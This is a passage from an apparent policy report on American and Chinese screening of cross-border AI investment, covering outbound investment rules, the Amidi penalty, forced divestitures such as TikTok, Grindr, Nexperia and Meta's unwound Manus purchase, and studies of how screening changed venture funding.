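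Rhodium Group writes that the Treasury "struggled" to justify its review after Manus had moved its legal home to Singapore. It thinks the broader definition of a principal place of business was probably meant to prevent a repeat. That definition might have been enough in early 2025, when much of Manus's work was still in China, but it would have become less useful as the company moved its core staff to Singapore. The test of who directs the management would have settled the matter more simply, since the founders were Chinese.

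The Treasury has announced no penalty against Benchmark, and its first announced penalty under the program, in 2026, was against another company. This does not show that the Treasury accepted the lawyers' reasoning, because it rarely explains why it closes a review. But the case exposed a weakness in Part 850. A start-up could rent its model from someone else, incorporate abroad and still accept American investment while its engineers stayed where they were.

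Neither government was content with the result. The Treasury rewrote its definitions, and Beijing later ordered Meta to unwind its purchase of the company.

### Enforcement so far

Cooley's *US Outbound Investment Enforcement Is Now Live* (2025) reports that the Treasury was already pursuing possible violations in May 2025, four months after the rule took effect. David Shogren, who runs the Treasury office that administers the program, previously directed monitoring and enforcement for CFIUS, according to Mondaq.

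The first fine came more than a year later, when the Treasury announced a $200,000 penalty against Amidi, LLC, on 7 October 2026. Simpson Thacher's *Treasury Announces First Enforcement Penalty* (2026) dates the penalty to July. According to the Treasury's *Treasury Issues First Penalty Under Outbound Investment Security Program, Fining Amidi $200,000* (2026), a Chinese fund that Amidi controlled invested about $92,478 in Noematrix, a Shanghai company that develops AI for robots, on 19 April 2025. Amidi is the parent of the organization behind Plug and Play Tech Center, which supports start-ups and introduces them to large companies.

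The rule allowed this investment but required Amidi to report it, and Amidi failed to do so. The duty to report probably came from the provision on AI that controls robots, although the Treasury's announcement mentions only the company's field. The case also depended on an American parent's duty to report what its foreign subsidiary does. An investor who thought American law didn't cover a Chinese fund investing Chinese money in a Chinese company would have made the same mistake.

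The fine was more than twice the size of the investment. The maximum penalty is the greater of twice the deal's value and a fixed sum, which US Treasury's *Notice on Penalty Inflation Adjustments for Civil Monetary Penalties* (2025) set at $377,700 for that year. Without the fixed sum, Amidi could not have owed more than about $185,000. The Treasury found the deal through its own monitoring of the market. By imposing the fine, it showed that it would pursue a minor paperwork failure and that small investors can face large penalties.

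The US Treasury Department received only about 100 notifications in the program's first 21 months, for chips and AI together. They came from venture firms, asset managers, banks and individual entrepreneurs. The total doesn't measure how well investors comply, because it excludes deals that they abandoned or hid. The Treasury said it was watching investments that may have been banned or that nobody had reported, so more cases could follow. Wiseman and Tang quote Ryan Majerus, a former US trade official, who expects the new rule to be "more enforcement-minded".

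### China's controls on outgoing money and on foreign backers

A Chinese company must deal with the authorities before it invests abroad, whereas an American investor may generally send money abroad unless a rule forbids it. Under National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) measures in force since March 2018, a Chinese company needs approval for projects in sensitive countries or sectors and must file the rest with the commission. The Commerce Ministry runs a parallel procedure, and banks check the paperwork before they convert the currency.

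Those measures mostly reflected fear of capital flight. After a wave of Chinese purchases abroad in 2016, Beijing put property, hotels, cinemas and sports clubs on its restricted list, but not AI. The same policy did forbid investments that would transfer technology China bans from export, which linked its controls on outgoing investment to its separate controls on AI technology exports.

The 2018 measures also had a gap that mattered to start-ups. They covered companies, and individuals who invested through foreign entities they already controlled, but not Chinese citizens who invested abroad directly. A founder who set up a Singapore company with personal savings could therefore avoid the NDRC's procedure, though the foreign-exchange authorities might still require registration. The founder would then move the business by having the new company hire its engineers and take ownership of its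 code. These steps can move a whole company out of China, though none of them looks much like an outbound investment.

China's outbound investment regulations of 1 July 2026 are the newest part of this system. Rhodium Group discusses them alongside Part 851, writing that Beijing "builds up its own outbound restrictions in parallel" and that the truce between the two countries was already shaky. Both governments restrict outbound investment, but for different reasons. The Treasury wants to keep American money and advice from strengthening Chinese companies. Beijing has more reason to worry that those companies will leave and take their founders and code with them, as Manus did.

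In July 2026 Reuters reported that the Chinese government was also holding talks with AI firms about who may fund them. Such talks could reach the minority stakes that China's formal review usually misses, because officials can discourage a founder from selling a 5 percent stake to an American investor, and the founder may look for money elsewhere, without a formal rule. A report of talks is weaker evidence than a published measure, and companies may have received different messages.

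If Beijing does limit American backers, it will block some of the same investments as Part 851. An American fund would face a ban at home and an unwilling seller in China. The effects of the two policies would be hard to separate, and removing one of them might change very little.

China's Commerce Ministry objected to Part 851, although China also requires permission for sensitive investments abroad and is talking to its own start-ups about which investors to accept. China therefore already accepts that cross-border capital can be a security matter, which weakens its objection to the principle of outbound screening. Its objection to the flat ban on AI investment is stronger, because the ban would affect many companies with no connection to the military.

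### Does money carry know-how?

The American case for outbound screening is based on the advice, contacts and reputation that come with a venture firm's money. Supporters of the rule argue that a Chinese company would find these difficult to buy separately.

The argument against screening is that other investors would replace American ones. Chinese technology companies, state-backed funds and Gulf investors also have money to invest, and some leading Chinese developers never needed American backers. DeepSeek, for example, was funded by the profits of High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund run by the same founder. If other investors replace every American who leaves, the United States gives up returns and influence and gains nothing.

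According to Rhodium Group, US Treasury officials worry that American drug companies will lose access to Chinese discoveries while European rivals keep buying them. Rhodium expects Washington to press its trading partners to adopt similar rules. The European Union has moved more slowly. In January 2025 the European Commission asked member states to review their companies' investments abroad in chips, AI and quantum technology, but it did not ban any. Until allies go further, Chinese founders who lose American investors can still look for funding in places such as Paris or Abu Dhabi.

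There is little direct evidence on how easily Chinese AI companies can replace American investors. A useful study would compare companies that lost American investors with similar Chinese ones that never had any, and track how quickly each hired, raised money and released products. Without such a study, the best guide is the kind of help the investors provided. Money is the easiest part to replace, and a large Chinese company can offer customers and computing power that an American fund can't. Knowledge of how to sell in the United States and a reputation that attracts foreign staff are harder to find elsewhere.

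In the Amidi case, $92,478 is very unlikely to have changed the prospects of a robotics company in Shanghai. Any risk from the investment came from the network of companies and advisers around Plug and Play. A rule aimed at that risk would restrict board seats, introductions and technical advice more than cash. Part 851 would instead ban a minority stake in an AI company whether or not the investor took an active role. Its defenders can reply that a share purchase leaves a record, while an investor's phone calls are almost impossible to police.

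Know-how and people can also move toward the investor. American backing helped make it possible for Manus to leave China, and Meta later tried to absorb it. If many Chinese start-ups would follow Manus abroad, a ban on funding them would keep talent in China that might otherwise have gone to Singapore or California. Beijing's order to undo Meta's purchase suggests that Chinese officials feared losing such talent. But one unusually successful company is weak evidence about the typical case, and most Chinese start-ups with American shareholders have stayed in China.

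The flat ban would also give the Treasury less information. Under Part 850, an investor who backs a mid-sized Chinese AI developer has to describe the company and the deal to the government. Under Part 851, there would be no lawful deals of that kind to report, so the Treasury would depend on its own monitoring, public tips and whatever investors volunteered.

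## Forced divestiture: TikTok, Manus and earlier cases

An owner under a forced divestiture order can usually look for a buyer and keep the proceeds. Unwinding an acquisition requires more, because the acquirer has to hand back technology, data and staff along with the shares, and someone has to raise the money to buy the company back.

When a government blocks a deal, it acts before the deal closes. In March 2018, President Trump stopped Broadcom, then based in Singapore, from buying the American chip designer Qualcomm. Because the deal had not closed, Broadcom had nothing to return.

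### Nexperia: control without ownership

A government can also let an owner keep its shares but take away its control of the company. The Netherlands did this in 2025 to Wingtech, the Chinese electronics company that owns Nexperia, a Dutch maker of basic chips for cars and appliances. Those chips have little to do with AI, but the case shows how far a state can go without ordering a sale.

On 30 September 2025 the Dutch economy minister invoked the Goods Availability Act, an emergency law from 1952. For a year, Nexperia would need his approval to move assets, technology or operations. A day later the Enterprise Chamber, the part of the Amsterdam Court of Appeal that handles corporate disputes, suspended the company's Chinese chief executive, and it soon placed almost all of Wingtech's shares in Nexperia under an administrator. The court acted under ordinary company law, at the request of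 Nexperia's own managers.

China then restricted exports from Nexperia's Chinese factories, carmakers ran short of chips, and in November 2025 the minister suspended his order, but the court's measures stayed in force. Yicai Global's *China’s Wingtech Plunges as Dutch Court Imposes Fresh Curbs* describes an interim ruling of November 2026 that further restricted Wingtech's dealings with Nexperia and its management. According to Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026), the court-appointed officials will ask investors whether they would buy a majority or minority stake. If the officials sell a majority against Wingtech's will, the sale will be hard to distinguish from a forced divestiture.

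Dutch judges could decide who ran Nexperia's head office but had little power over its factories in China, and the business has meanwhile split along national lines. Before the dispute, about 70 percent of Nexperia's shipments came from a plant in Dongguan, in southern China. Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute* reports that the plant is running again with a new supply chain. Li (2026) reports in *Nexperia takes Wingtech to court over alleged rival chip supply chain* that Nexperia is seeking $2 billion from Wingtech and three other defendants for allegedly building a competing supply chain. A Dongguan court, meanwhile, froze about 2.14 billion yuan of assets belonging to Nexperia and a related company, along with Nexperia's stakes in four Chinese subsidiaries, according to Global Times' *Chinese court freezes Nexperia-linked assets*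 (2026).

Nexperia had earlier gone through a true forced divestiture. In November 2022, British ministers ordered it to sell at least 86 percent of a chip factory in Newport, Wales, and it sold the factory to the American company Vishay.

### Grindr, 2019–2020

Beijing Kunlun Tech, a Chinese games company, bought 60 percent of the American dating app Grindr in 2016 and the rest in 2018. It filed neither purchase with CFIUS. The committee, which can review unfiled deals, later concluded that Kunlun's ownership was a security risk. In May 2019 Kunlun agreed to sell by June 2020. It sold Grindr to a group of US investors for about $608 million, roughly two and a half times what it had paid.

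The shares, code and staff were easy to transfer because Grindr was already a separate American company and the buyers took all of it. The data was harder to deal with, because Reuters had reported that Kunlun gave engineers in Beijing access to the personal information of millions of Americans, including private messages and HIV status. The sale ended that access but did not rule out that someone had kept a copy. Reuters also reported that the winning bidder had ties to Kunlun, so the sale may not have fully separated Grindr from its former owner.

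### TikTok

ByteDance, a Chinese-founded company whose parent is registered in the Cayman Islands, bought the American video app Musical.ly in November 2017 and merged it into TikTok. American officials worried about the risk to user data and feared that Beijing could make ByteDance manipulate what Americans saw. A Chinese disputes lawyer writing for the legal publisher Chambers counts four powers that the United States used in turn. CFIUS reviewed the Musical.ly purchase retroactively, and in August 2020 President Trump ordered ByteDance to give up TikTok's American assets and data. A separate order under emergency powers sought to ban transactions with ByteDance, but President Biden revoked it in 2021. Congress banned the app from federal devices in 2022 and passed the Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act in April 2024.

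Under the 2024 law, app stores and hosting companies that carried TikTok would face fines of up to $5,000 per American user unless ByteDance completed a "qualified divestiture" by 19 January 2025. ByteDance sued, but the Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law two days before the deadline, reasoning that the app's data on some 170 million Americans gave Congress enough cause to act. The court did not decide whether the fear of manipulated content would have justified the law by itself.

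TikTok went offline for about half a day. President Trump then took office and declined to enforce the law. He issued five orders that delayed enforcement while his officials negotiated a deal. In the last order, in September 2025, he declared the planned arrangement a qualified divestiture, and the companies set up the TikTok USDS Joint Venture in January 2026.

The American cloud company Oracle, the private equity firm Silver Lake and the Abu Dhabi investment company MGX each took 15 percent. Other new investors took 5 percent between them. Affiliates of ByteDance's existing investors hold 30.1 percent. ByteDance keeps 19.9 percent, a figure chosen because under the 2024 law a Chinese stake of 20 percent is enough to make a company "controlled by a foreign adversary".

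Americans kept the same app, but the venture stores their data in Oracle's cloud and sets the content moderation rules for the American service. ByteDance's side keeps other parts of the business, including advertising, online shopping and the links that let Americans see foreign videos.

The recommendation algorithm, which picks the next video, was the hardest part of the deal. China had added this type of technology to its export-control list in August 2020, so ByteDance could not sell it without Beijing's consent. In September 2025 a Chinese official said the two governments had agreed on licensing the algorithm and other intellectual property. The venture is to start from ByteDance's design, then retrain, test and update the algorithm on American users' data in Oracle's cloud.

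It is doubtful that the TikTok deal meets the 2024 law, which rules out any continuing operational relationship with the former owner and names cooperation on a recommendation algorithm as an example. A one-time license with no further contact might pass, but an arrangement in which ByteDance keeps supplying updates or engineers probably wouldn't. The law leaves the decision to the president, who has determined that the deal complies.

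By the summer of 2026 the administration was treating the security problem as solved. Government lawyers concluded that officials could use TikTok again, and Sunil (2026), in *Trump lifts TikTok ban on federal devices after ownership transfer*, reported the lifting of the ban in August. Mike Masnick objected in Techdirt's *Bytedance stories* that Congress had not repealed the 2022 law behind the ban. The law covers TikTok and any successor "developed or provided by ByteDance Limited" or by an entity that ByteDance owns. The government can fairly argue that a 19.9 percent shareholder such as ByteDance doesn't own a company. It is harder to argue that ByteDance didn't develop TikTok, since ByteDance wrote the app.

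### Manus: the purchase and the order

Engineers at Beijing Butterfly Effect Technology, a company established in April 2022, built the early version of Manus, an agent that browses the web and writes reports. A Singapore company with nearly the same name was established around 2023, and Manus launched in March 2025. That summer the company moved its headquarters and core team to Singapore. ChinaTechNews' *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026) reports that the company also laid off staff in China and removed its Chinese online presence. By December it had 105 employees in Singapore, Tokyo and San Francisco and annual recurring revenue above $100 million.

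On 29 December 2025 Manus announced that it was joining Meta, the American owner of Facebook and Instagram. The companies never disclosed the price, which the press estimated at $2 billion to $2.5 billion. Meta said that no Chinese ownership would remain after the deal (Fortune, 2025).

On 8 January 2026 China's Commerce Ministry said that it would assess the purchase under its rules on export controls, technology trade, outbound investment, data transfers and cross-border mergers. In March the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had interviewed two Manus executives and advised them not to leave China for the time being. Tom's Hardware's *After spat with Chinese gov't, Meta cuts AI Manus off* reports that the authorities barred Xiao Hong, the chief executive, and his co-founder Ji Yichao from leaving. The Chambers lawyer notes that the Journal described guidance, not a formal ban,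 and that the ministry said in April it was unaware of the matter. In practice, such guidance may have restricted the founders almost as much as a ban.

On 27 April, the NDRC prohibited Meta's acquisition of Manus and told the parties to withdraw the transaction. Its one-sentence decision, quoted in *China blocks Meta's $2B acquisition of AI startup Manus* (Crellin, 2026), gave no reasons. The commission acted under China's 2021 security review measures, which also cover completed deals.

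The Chambers lawyer reconstructs why Chinese officials treated an American company's purchase of a Singaporean one as foreign investment in China. Chinese law covers investment that foreigners make in China "directly or indirectly". Much of the work on Manus took place in Beijing, and Xiao still held 28 percent of the Beijing company in early 2025. The official decision refers to the acquisition of "the Manus project" rather than to shares in a particular company, which suggests that officials treated the early research, the move to Singapore and the sale as one continuous history. On that reading, Meta's purchase would have given a foreigner control of a project with Chinese roots.

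This account is plausible, but it leaves open how much connection to China is enough. If a company with its headquarters and staff abroad still counts as Chinese, a founder can't easily know when a start-up stops being Chinese. Other governments also act against deals between foreign companies. In 2001 the European Commission blocked a merger between two American companies, General Electric and Honeywell, because of its expected effect on European markets. But the Commission applied turnover thresholds that any company could look up beforehand, and China has published no comparable test.

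Lawyers disagree about what worried Beijing. Zhou thinks the main concern was technology exports. The Chambers lawyer is more cautious, because the closest entry on the export-control list covers speech and interaction technology made specifically for Chinese and China's minority languages, while Manus had built its business on customers abroad. Of the possible legal grounds, the authorities have publicly acted only on the security review.

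### What Meta and Manus undid

According to The Decoder's *Meta scrambles to unwind Manus deal as Beijing's deadline looms*, which draws on the Wall Street Journal, Beijing gave Meta several weeks to ensure that all Chinese assets were restored and to remove from its systems the data and technology it had received.

Meta first separated its operations from those of Manus. Fan and Griffin report in *Meta starts unwinding Manus deal by splitting operations, data* that Manus staff lost access to Meta's internal data systems at the start of June, and that Meta's employees could no longer use Manus for internal projects. Meta staff were told in a memo to move existing Manus projects onto Meta's own systems.

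The money was harder to sort out because Meta had already paid Manus's investors, including the Chinese internet company Tencent, the Chinese venture firms ZhenFund and HSG, and the American firm Benchmark. In June, *Manus original investors plan to buy back AI firm from Meta* (The Business Times, 2026) described a plan by early investors, including the three Chinese ones, to buy the company back for $2 billion. Manus was also considering becoming a joint venture incorporated in China. By July, Tencent was negotiating for the largest stake, according to *Tencent in talks to become Manus' largest shareholder* (Dina, 2026).

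Manus' *A Note to Our Users* (2026) announced that, as part of the separation from Meta, the company would delete data that certain users had generated since Meta's purchase. The deletion would take place on 23 and 24 August, and those users could back up their data beforehand and restore it on 25 August. Manus said the deletion was needed to comply with regulations "in specific jurisdictions" but did not name them. It may have been referring to Beijing's demand that Meta give up transferred data, or to American limits on sending personal data to Chinese-owned companies, since Manus was about to return to Chinese investors.

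Manus became independent again on 1 September under its three founders. A month later its parent raised more than $500 million. According to *超33亿元！Manus拿下国内Agent创企最大单笔融资，腾讯投了* (2026), from the Chinese technology site 智东西, Boyu Capital and IDG Capital led the round, and existing shareholders Tencent, HSG (still known in China as Sequoia China) and ZhenFund also took part. Bloomberg had reported a planned valuation of $4 billion, twice the earlier figure. The company was hiring for 17 positions in China and abroad.

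Manus left Meta, but its ownership is not what it was in December 2025. Before the sale, its most prominent recent backer was the American firm Benchmark, which had a partner on the board. The investors in the October round are mostly Chinese, and Benchmark is not among them. Meta had promised that Manus would have no Chinese owners, but the order led the company to rely on them much more heavily than before the sale.

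| | Grindr | TikTok (US) | Manus | Nexperia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order | Sell | Sell or lose the market | Unwind | Seek approval for major changes; accept court administrators |
| Power | CFIUS review of unfiled deals | 2024 law | Security review measures | 1952 emergency law; company law |
| Shares | US-based investors bought all | ByteDance kept 19.9% | Founders' company left Meta; Chinese investors returned | Wingtech owns them without control |
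| Code and know-how | Went with the company | ByteDance licenses the algorithm | Meta told to remove it; its engineers keep what they learned | Each side works separately |
| Data | Past access could not be reversed | In Oracle's cloud | Some users' data deleted, then restored from backup | Not the main issue |
| Staff | Went with the company | Split between the venture and ByteDance's side | Back under the founders | Split between Dutch and Chinese operations |

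### Can an order undo a transfer?

An unwinding order can be expected to reverse a transfer of technology only if the buyer gained the technology through the purchase, officials can identify what was transferred, and the buyer can return or destroy it. Someone must also be able to check that the buyer has done so.

Meta could have studied Manus as a customer, but buying the company gave it the source code, the engineers and the right to build on their work. The agent ran on other companies' models, so Tom's Hardware overstates what Meta got when it places the company's value in its "model weights and engineering know-how". The more valuable part was probably the software around those models, which divides a task into steps, picks a tool for each and checks the results. An engineer who understands such a system can write a new version without copying its code.

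Meta can list the files it received from Manus, but identifying all the technology that moved is harder. eWeek's *Manus Separates From Meta as $2 Billion AI Deal Falls Apart* cites a South China Morning Post report that Meta had built Manus's capabilities into products including Instagram. Once a company's own programmers have rewritten a feature and connected it to other systems, nobody can say exactly where the acquired technology ends. Moving Manus projects onto Meta's systems also preserved what Meta's staff had made with the tool, if not the tool itself.

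Shares can be returned at a negotiated price, and files can be deleted, but a lawyer writing for Chambers doubts that shared data can be completely erased and asks how anyone would reverse the merging of teams and systems. Know-how is even harder to reverse. Tom's Hardware points out that no ban can take back what Meta's engineers learned in the months before the separation from Manus, and neither the American nor the Chinese system has a procedure for removing that knowledge. A court can forbid a person to use a trade secret, but only if it can describe the secret.

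Verification is the weakest part of these divestitures. According to Tom's Hardware, Meta had not said how it would prove to the NDRC that it had removed Manus's technology. Chinese officials would need to inspect the code of an American company that doesn't operate its social networks in China, and Meta would be reluctant to let them. TikTok's arrangement provides for better verification, because Oracle hosts the system and is responsible for auditing it. But Oracle also owns 15 percent of the venture, so it has a financial interest in the business it audits.

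Supporters of these orders can reasonably reply that stopping future transfers has value even if past ones can't be reversed. AI products change quickly. In late September Manus released version 2.0, built on a new framework. In one test configuration, the framework used 23.2 percent fewer tokens (the units of text that a model processes) than the earlier system and cost 32 percent less to run. Meta has none of that later work. Its engineers remember a version that Manus has already replaced, although general lessons about how to build agents will outlast any release.

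The same reasoning supports the order against ByteDance, which was driven more by fear of continuing control than of past theft. Data collected on an American teenager in 2021 loses some of its value each year, but the power to choose what 170 million people see does not. A sale removes that power completely only if ByteDance also loses influence over the algorithm, so the algorithm license matters more than ByteDance's 19.9 percent stake. The stake gives ByteDance money and some say in the company, while regular updates to the algorithm would give it a way to affect the recommendations themselves.

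Divestiture was best suited to Grindr because the company could stand alone and its owner's main advantage was access to data. It suits an AI company poorly when the aim is to get back something the buyer has already learned. A government then gains more by reviewing the deal before it closes. Meta and Manus closed their deal without first getting regulatory approval, which the Chambers lawyer advises companies to make a condition of closing.

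### Protection or bargaining

Zhou presents the Manus decision as a lawful use of an established review process that resembles the American one. He argues that China was inclined to resist foreign takeovers long before the AI rivalry, citing cases such as Coca-Cola's bid for the juice maker Huiyuan.

Others think the government chose its timing deliberately. *China Unwinds Meta's Acquisition of Manus* (2026), by the law firm O'Melveny, calls the timing "hardly accidental" and discusses it alongside American restrictions on investment and chips. The Decoder reports that officials negotiated over concessions before the ban. Talks alone prove little, since Chinese law, like American law, allows officials to approve a deal with conditions. The Chambers lawyer thinks the bare, final decision probably followed a failed round of such talks.

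If Beijing had meant its Manus order as a bargaining chip, it should have been willing to give the order up for something else, but it did not publicly do so. Manus had already left Meta by the time the two governments agreed in September to notify each other of AI incidents. This fits a protective motive better than a bargaining one, though China was protecting more than its security. Zhou writes that the sale might have strengthened American competitiveness at China's expense. The Chambers lawyer calls the decision protection for the domestic AI industry and a warning to founders who build a company in China and then sell it abroad.

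Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, argued that the decision did not prohibit AI companies from going abroad. The outcome partly supports this, since Manus still serves customers worldwide and stores their data in the United States and Singapore. The account also called the decision unusual in timing and force and connected it with AI competition entering a "white-hot stage", which is close to what O'Melveny suspected.

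TikTok fits the bargaining view better, at least after January 2025. Congress passed the law as a security measure with bipartisan support, and the Supreme Court upheld it. President Trump then left it unenforced for a year, and in March 2025 he suggested that he might lower tariffs on China to get a deal. Masnick argues that the alarm over TikTok vanished once Trump's allies took control, even though the app stayed the same. That goes too far in one respect, because the new ownership and Oracle's custody of the data do reduce the risk that Congress described. But if Trump had considered the danger urgent, he would be unlikely to have offered tariff cuts for a deal or accepted one that left the algorithm's origin unchanged.

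Owners can also find out more under the American system than under the Chinese one. ByteDance could read a congressional committee's report, challenge the law before two courts and receive written judgments. Meta received one sentence and could not appeal. Because the American reasons were published, outsiders can see where the TikTok settlement departs from the original concern. For Manus, they can only compare the order with lawyers' guesses.

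Nexperia was the clearest case of a bargain. The Dutch minister gave up his powers over the company after China had cut off chips that European carmakers needed, and he called this a gesture of goodwill toward Beijing.

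## What screening has changed in funding and company ties

Governments have ordered few sales like those of Grindr and Manus. Most of the money that moved between the American and Chinese AI industries stopped without any order, because investors stopped offering it or founders stopped asking for it. The size of the fall is fairly clear, but it is harder to establish how much of it screening caused, since investors had several other reasons to leave in the same years.

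### How far funding fell

The usual baseline for American investment in Chinese AI covers 2015 to 2021. Using the commercial database Crunchbase, researchers found 401 deals with American investors, 17 percent of the total. Those deals raised $40.2 billion, or 37 percent of everything that Chinese AI companies raised. That sum includes money from all investors in those rounds, and the researchers could not separate out the American share, but KrASIA's *China AI startups draw early funding from U.S. investors* attributes all of it to the Americans. CNAS's *A Call for Overdue Action to Rein In Outbound Investment* (2023) lists 760 deals through 2023 but almost the same total, $40.29 billion, so its dollar figure may be out of date.

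The newest yearly figures come from PitchBook, another data company. *Where Capital Is Flowing in China's AI Market* (Tng and George, 2026) gives total venture funding for Chinese AI and the share that went into deals with at least one foreign investor from any country. Multiplying the two gives the maximum that foreign investors could have contributed, since Chinese investors also put money into those deals.

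| Year | Venture funding for Chinese AI | Share in deals with a foreign investor | Value of those deals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $23.3 billion | 10% at most | $2.3 billion at most |
| 2023 | $7.8 billion | 3.7% | $0.3 billion |
| 2025 | $10.5 billion | 7.1% | $0.7 billion |
| 2026, to 12 April | $9.1 billion | 21.6% | $2.0 billion |

The jump in 2026 comes from very few deals. Foreigners took part in about eight of the 286 deals in those months (2.9 percent), so the share could easily drop again by the end of the year.

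PitchBook's peak share is far below the 37 percent in the Crunchbase study, even though PitchBook counts investors from every foreign country. The two companies probably classify some investors differently. A firm such as Sequoia China, which worked from China under an American name, could count as Chinese or American. Changes within one database are therefore more reliable than comparisons between the two.

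The figures for American investors alone cover all industries, not just AI. According to China Innovation Watch, using Dealroom data, Americans supplied over 20 percent of Chinese start-up funding in 2017–2018 and less than 2 percent in early 2025. At that rate, they supplied less than $140 million of the $6.9 billion Chinese start-ups raised in the first quarter of 2025. Other foreign investors had not replaced them by 2024, when Bauerle Danzman (2024), in *Statement for the Record*, told a congressional commission that the United States was still the main overseas investor in China.

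Chinese investment in the United States has also shrunk. Private equity and venture firms from mainland China and Hong Kong backed $26.11 billion of investment there in 2021, $8.89 billion in 2024 and $5.96 billion in 2025 up to 23 December, according to S&P Global (2026). The number of deals fell from 438 to 164 over the same period. These totals don't separate out AI, so they don't show how much went to American AI companies. ThePrint's *Chinese investment in US seen stagnant even if Xi-Trump summit happens* (2026), an account of a Rhodium Group study, describes the two countries' AI spending as mostly sealed off from each other.

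### Other reasons investors left

Venture funding in China involving American investors fell steeply twice before Part 850, the outbound screening rule, took effect in January 2025, so the rule itself caused neither fall. Park, in *Last Year, US Venture Investment in China Plummeted to One-Quarter*, reports that American venture investment in Chinese start-ups fell from $17.4 billion in 2018 to less than $4 billion in 2019, four years before President Biden ordered any outbound screening. S&P Global (2024), using a different count, found that funding rounds in mainland China with American venture investors raised $8.26 billion in 2022 and $3.93 billion in 2023.

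Fear of the rule may have contributed to the later drop in investment. In August 2023, InvestmentNews reported in *US venture capitalists gain greater access to China* that the prospect of legislation and political tension had led many firms to pull back long before the order. Chinese investors also pulled back before a law passed. Brody reports in *Chinese Investments in US Startups Drop Amid Wider Scrutiny of Tech Deals* that their investment in American start-ups hit a record early in 2018 and began to fall in May, three months before FIRRMA became law but while Congress was already debating it. Some Chinese firms closed their American offices, and others restructured deals to avoid review.

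Beijing also drove investors away. *China is turning away from a private-led system*, published by Science Business, says Beijing began insisting on Chinese ownership of strategic technology companies around 2020, and blames that policy for ending the American listing of Didi, a ride-hailing company, in 2021. Investors have less reason to buy into a company if they can't count on it being listed abroad.

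Domestic regulation can also reduce foreign investment, as an older Chinese law shows. China passed its Cybersecurity Law, which tightened control over companies' data, in November 2016 and began enforcing it in June 2017. *The Short-Run Effects of the Cybersecurity Law on Venture Capital Investment* (Liu, Sengstschmid and Dou, 2024) compares China with nearly 70 other countries before and after the law. Deals in Chinese internet and software companies fell by about 8 percent after the law passed and 11 percent once it took effect. The fall came from foreign investors, while domestic investors did not cut back. The paper also dates a general slump in Chinese venture deals from March 2016, before the law passed, so the law may not explain all of the fall.

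Returns also collapsed, with an index of Chinese venture returns negative or close to zero from the start of 2021 to late 2023, according to slides by the Harvard economist Josh Lerner. Investors in China launched 990 venture funds in 2021 and only 349 in 2022. The US Federal Reserve raised interest rates from near zero in early 2022 to more than 5 percent in 2023, which made safe bonds more attractive relative to risky start-ups everywhere. The American chip controls of October 2022 gave investors a reason to doubt Chinese AI companies in particular, because those companies might not get the hardware they needed.

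### What the causal studies found

Economists try to measure the effect of a rule by comparing industries it covers with industries it does not, before and after it starts. A rise in interest rates or a general worsening of political relations should affect both groups, so any extra fall in investment in the covered industries probably comes from the rule. The method fails if something else hit the covered industries harder at the same time.

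The best evidence of this kind concerns the 2018 reform of CFIUS. *Should Governments Restrict Foreign Investments in Startups?* (Paine, Townsend and Xu, 2025) reviews a study by Paine of the 27 industries in which the government first made some filings compulsory. After the reform, Chinese venture firms funded about 39 percent fewer American start-ups in those industries than in the comparison group. The total number of start-ups that received venture funding fell by 10 percent.

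That second figure is larger than the loss of Chinese investors alone would explain. They had joined only about a tenth of the funding rounds in those industries, so a 39 percent cut in their activity would remove about 4 percent of rounds even if nobody replaced them. The rest of the fall came from other investors. American firms that had invested alongside Chinese ones reduced their investment in American start-ups by about 29 percent relative to their investment elsewhere. Some start-ups also struggled to raise their next round after losing a Chinese backer, perhaps because new investors wondered why the old one had left.

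Biotechnology provides the most detailed evidence. Before the reform, American drug start-ups with Chinese investors were 22 percent more likely to register clinical trials in China, which suggests that the investors helped them enter that market. After the reform, start-ups that had raised Chinese money became more likely to suspend drug projects or license them to other companies. The effect was strongest where the Chinese firm had led the funding round.

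These results probably exaggerate the reform's effect on American AI companies. The 27 industries included biotechnology and chipmaking but not AI software, and AI developers have less use than biotechnology companies for help with Chinese drug trials. Funding for AI is also far easier to find, so an American AI start-up that loses a Chinese investor today has many other potential investors. AI companies raised $258.7 billion in venture capital worldwide in 2025, 61 percent of the total, according to OECD's *AI firms capture 61 percent of global venture capital in 2025* (2026).

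The reform also seems to have achieved part of its purpose. Before 2018, when American drug start-ups made progress, Chinese start-ups working on similar treatments with the same Chinese investors tended to make progress too. Afterward the link weakened and the Chinese companies fell further behind. Paine and colleagues also describe research on corporate investments in American start-ups between 1976 and 2015, which found that patenting in the same technology later rose in the investor's home country. The effect was two to three times as large for Chinese investors as for the average investor. Whether these gains justify the costs depends on how much security damage leaked knowledge does, which nobody can observe. In one model, tighter barriers are better if the damage is worth 2.3 percent of national output, and looser ones are better if it is modest.

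Two other studies suggest that screening deters far more deals than it blocks:

- Eichenauer, Köppl and Köppl-Turyna (2025), in *Investment Screening and Venture Capital*, studied Europe, where countries began screening different sectors at different times. Cross-border venture deals fell by about 21 percent in screened sectors, and late-stage deals by 37 percent, although governments prohibit only about 1 percent of the deals they screen. The estimates imply a drop of nearly 60 percent for deals with an investor from outside the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries that does not include China.
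- He, Huang and Jia (2025), in *Shielding or Stifling?*, looked at American start-ups in sectors where news broke that CFIUS had blocked a foreign takeover. Between 2008 and 2017, the start-ups' patents fell by about 18 percent after such news, even at companies that had no foreign buyer. The authors' explanation is that founders expect to sell one day, and a smaller pool of buyers makes the technology worth less.

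Economists do not appear to have published a comparable study of the 2023 executive order. Such a study would be difficult to do well because the administration discussed the order for many months before issuing it, so investors reacted at different times, and because the worldwide AI boom began in the same period.

On the available evidence, inbound screening caused a substantial part of the fall in Chinese investment in sensitive American industries. The evidence that outbound screening reduced American investment in China is weaker. Most of that money had left before the rule took effect, and expectation of the rule was only one of several reasons. But Chinese AI companies are attracting foreign investors again, so the rule can still keep American money out. For that reason alone, Part 851 could have a larger effect than Part 850.

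### Where Chinese companies found money instead

Emily Weinstein, one of the researchers behind the 2015–2021 count, told KrASIA that Chinese AI companies "are going to find the money regardless". She thought an American backer's name mattered more than its money. Later events mostly support her view that the companies would find funding.

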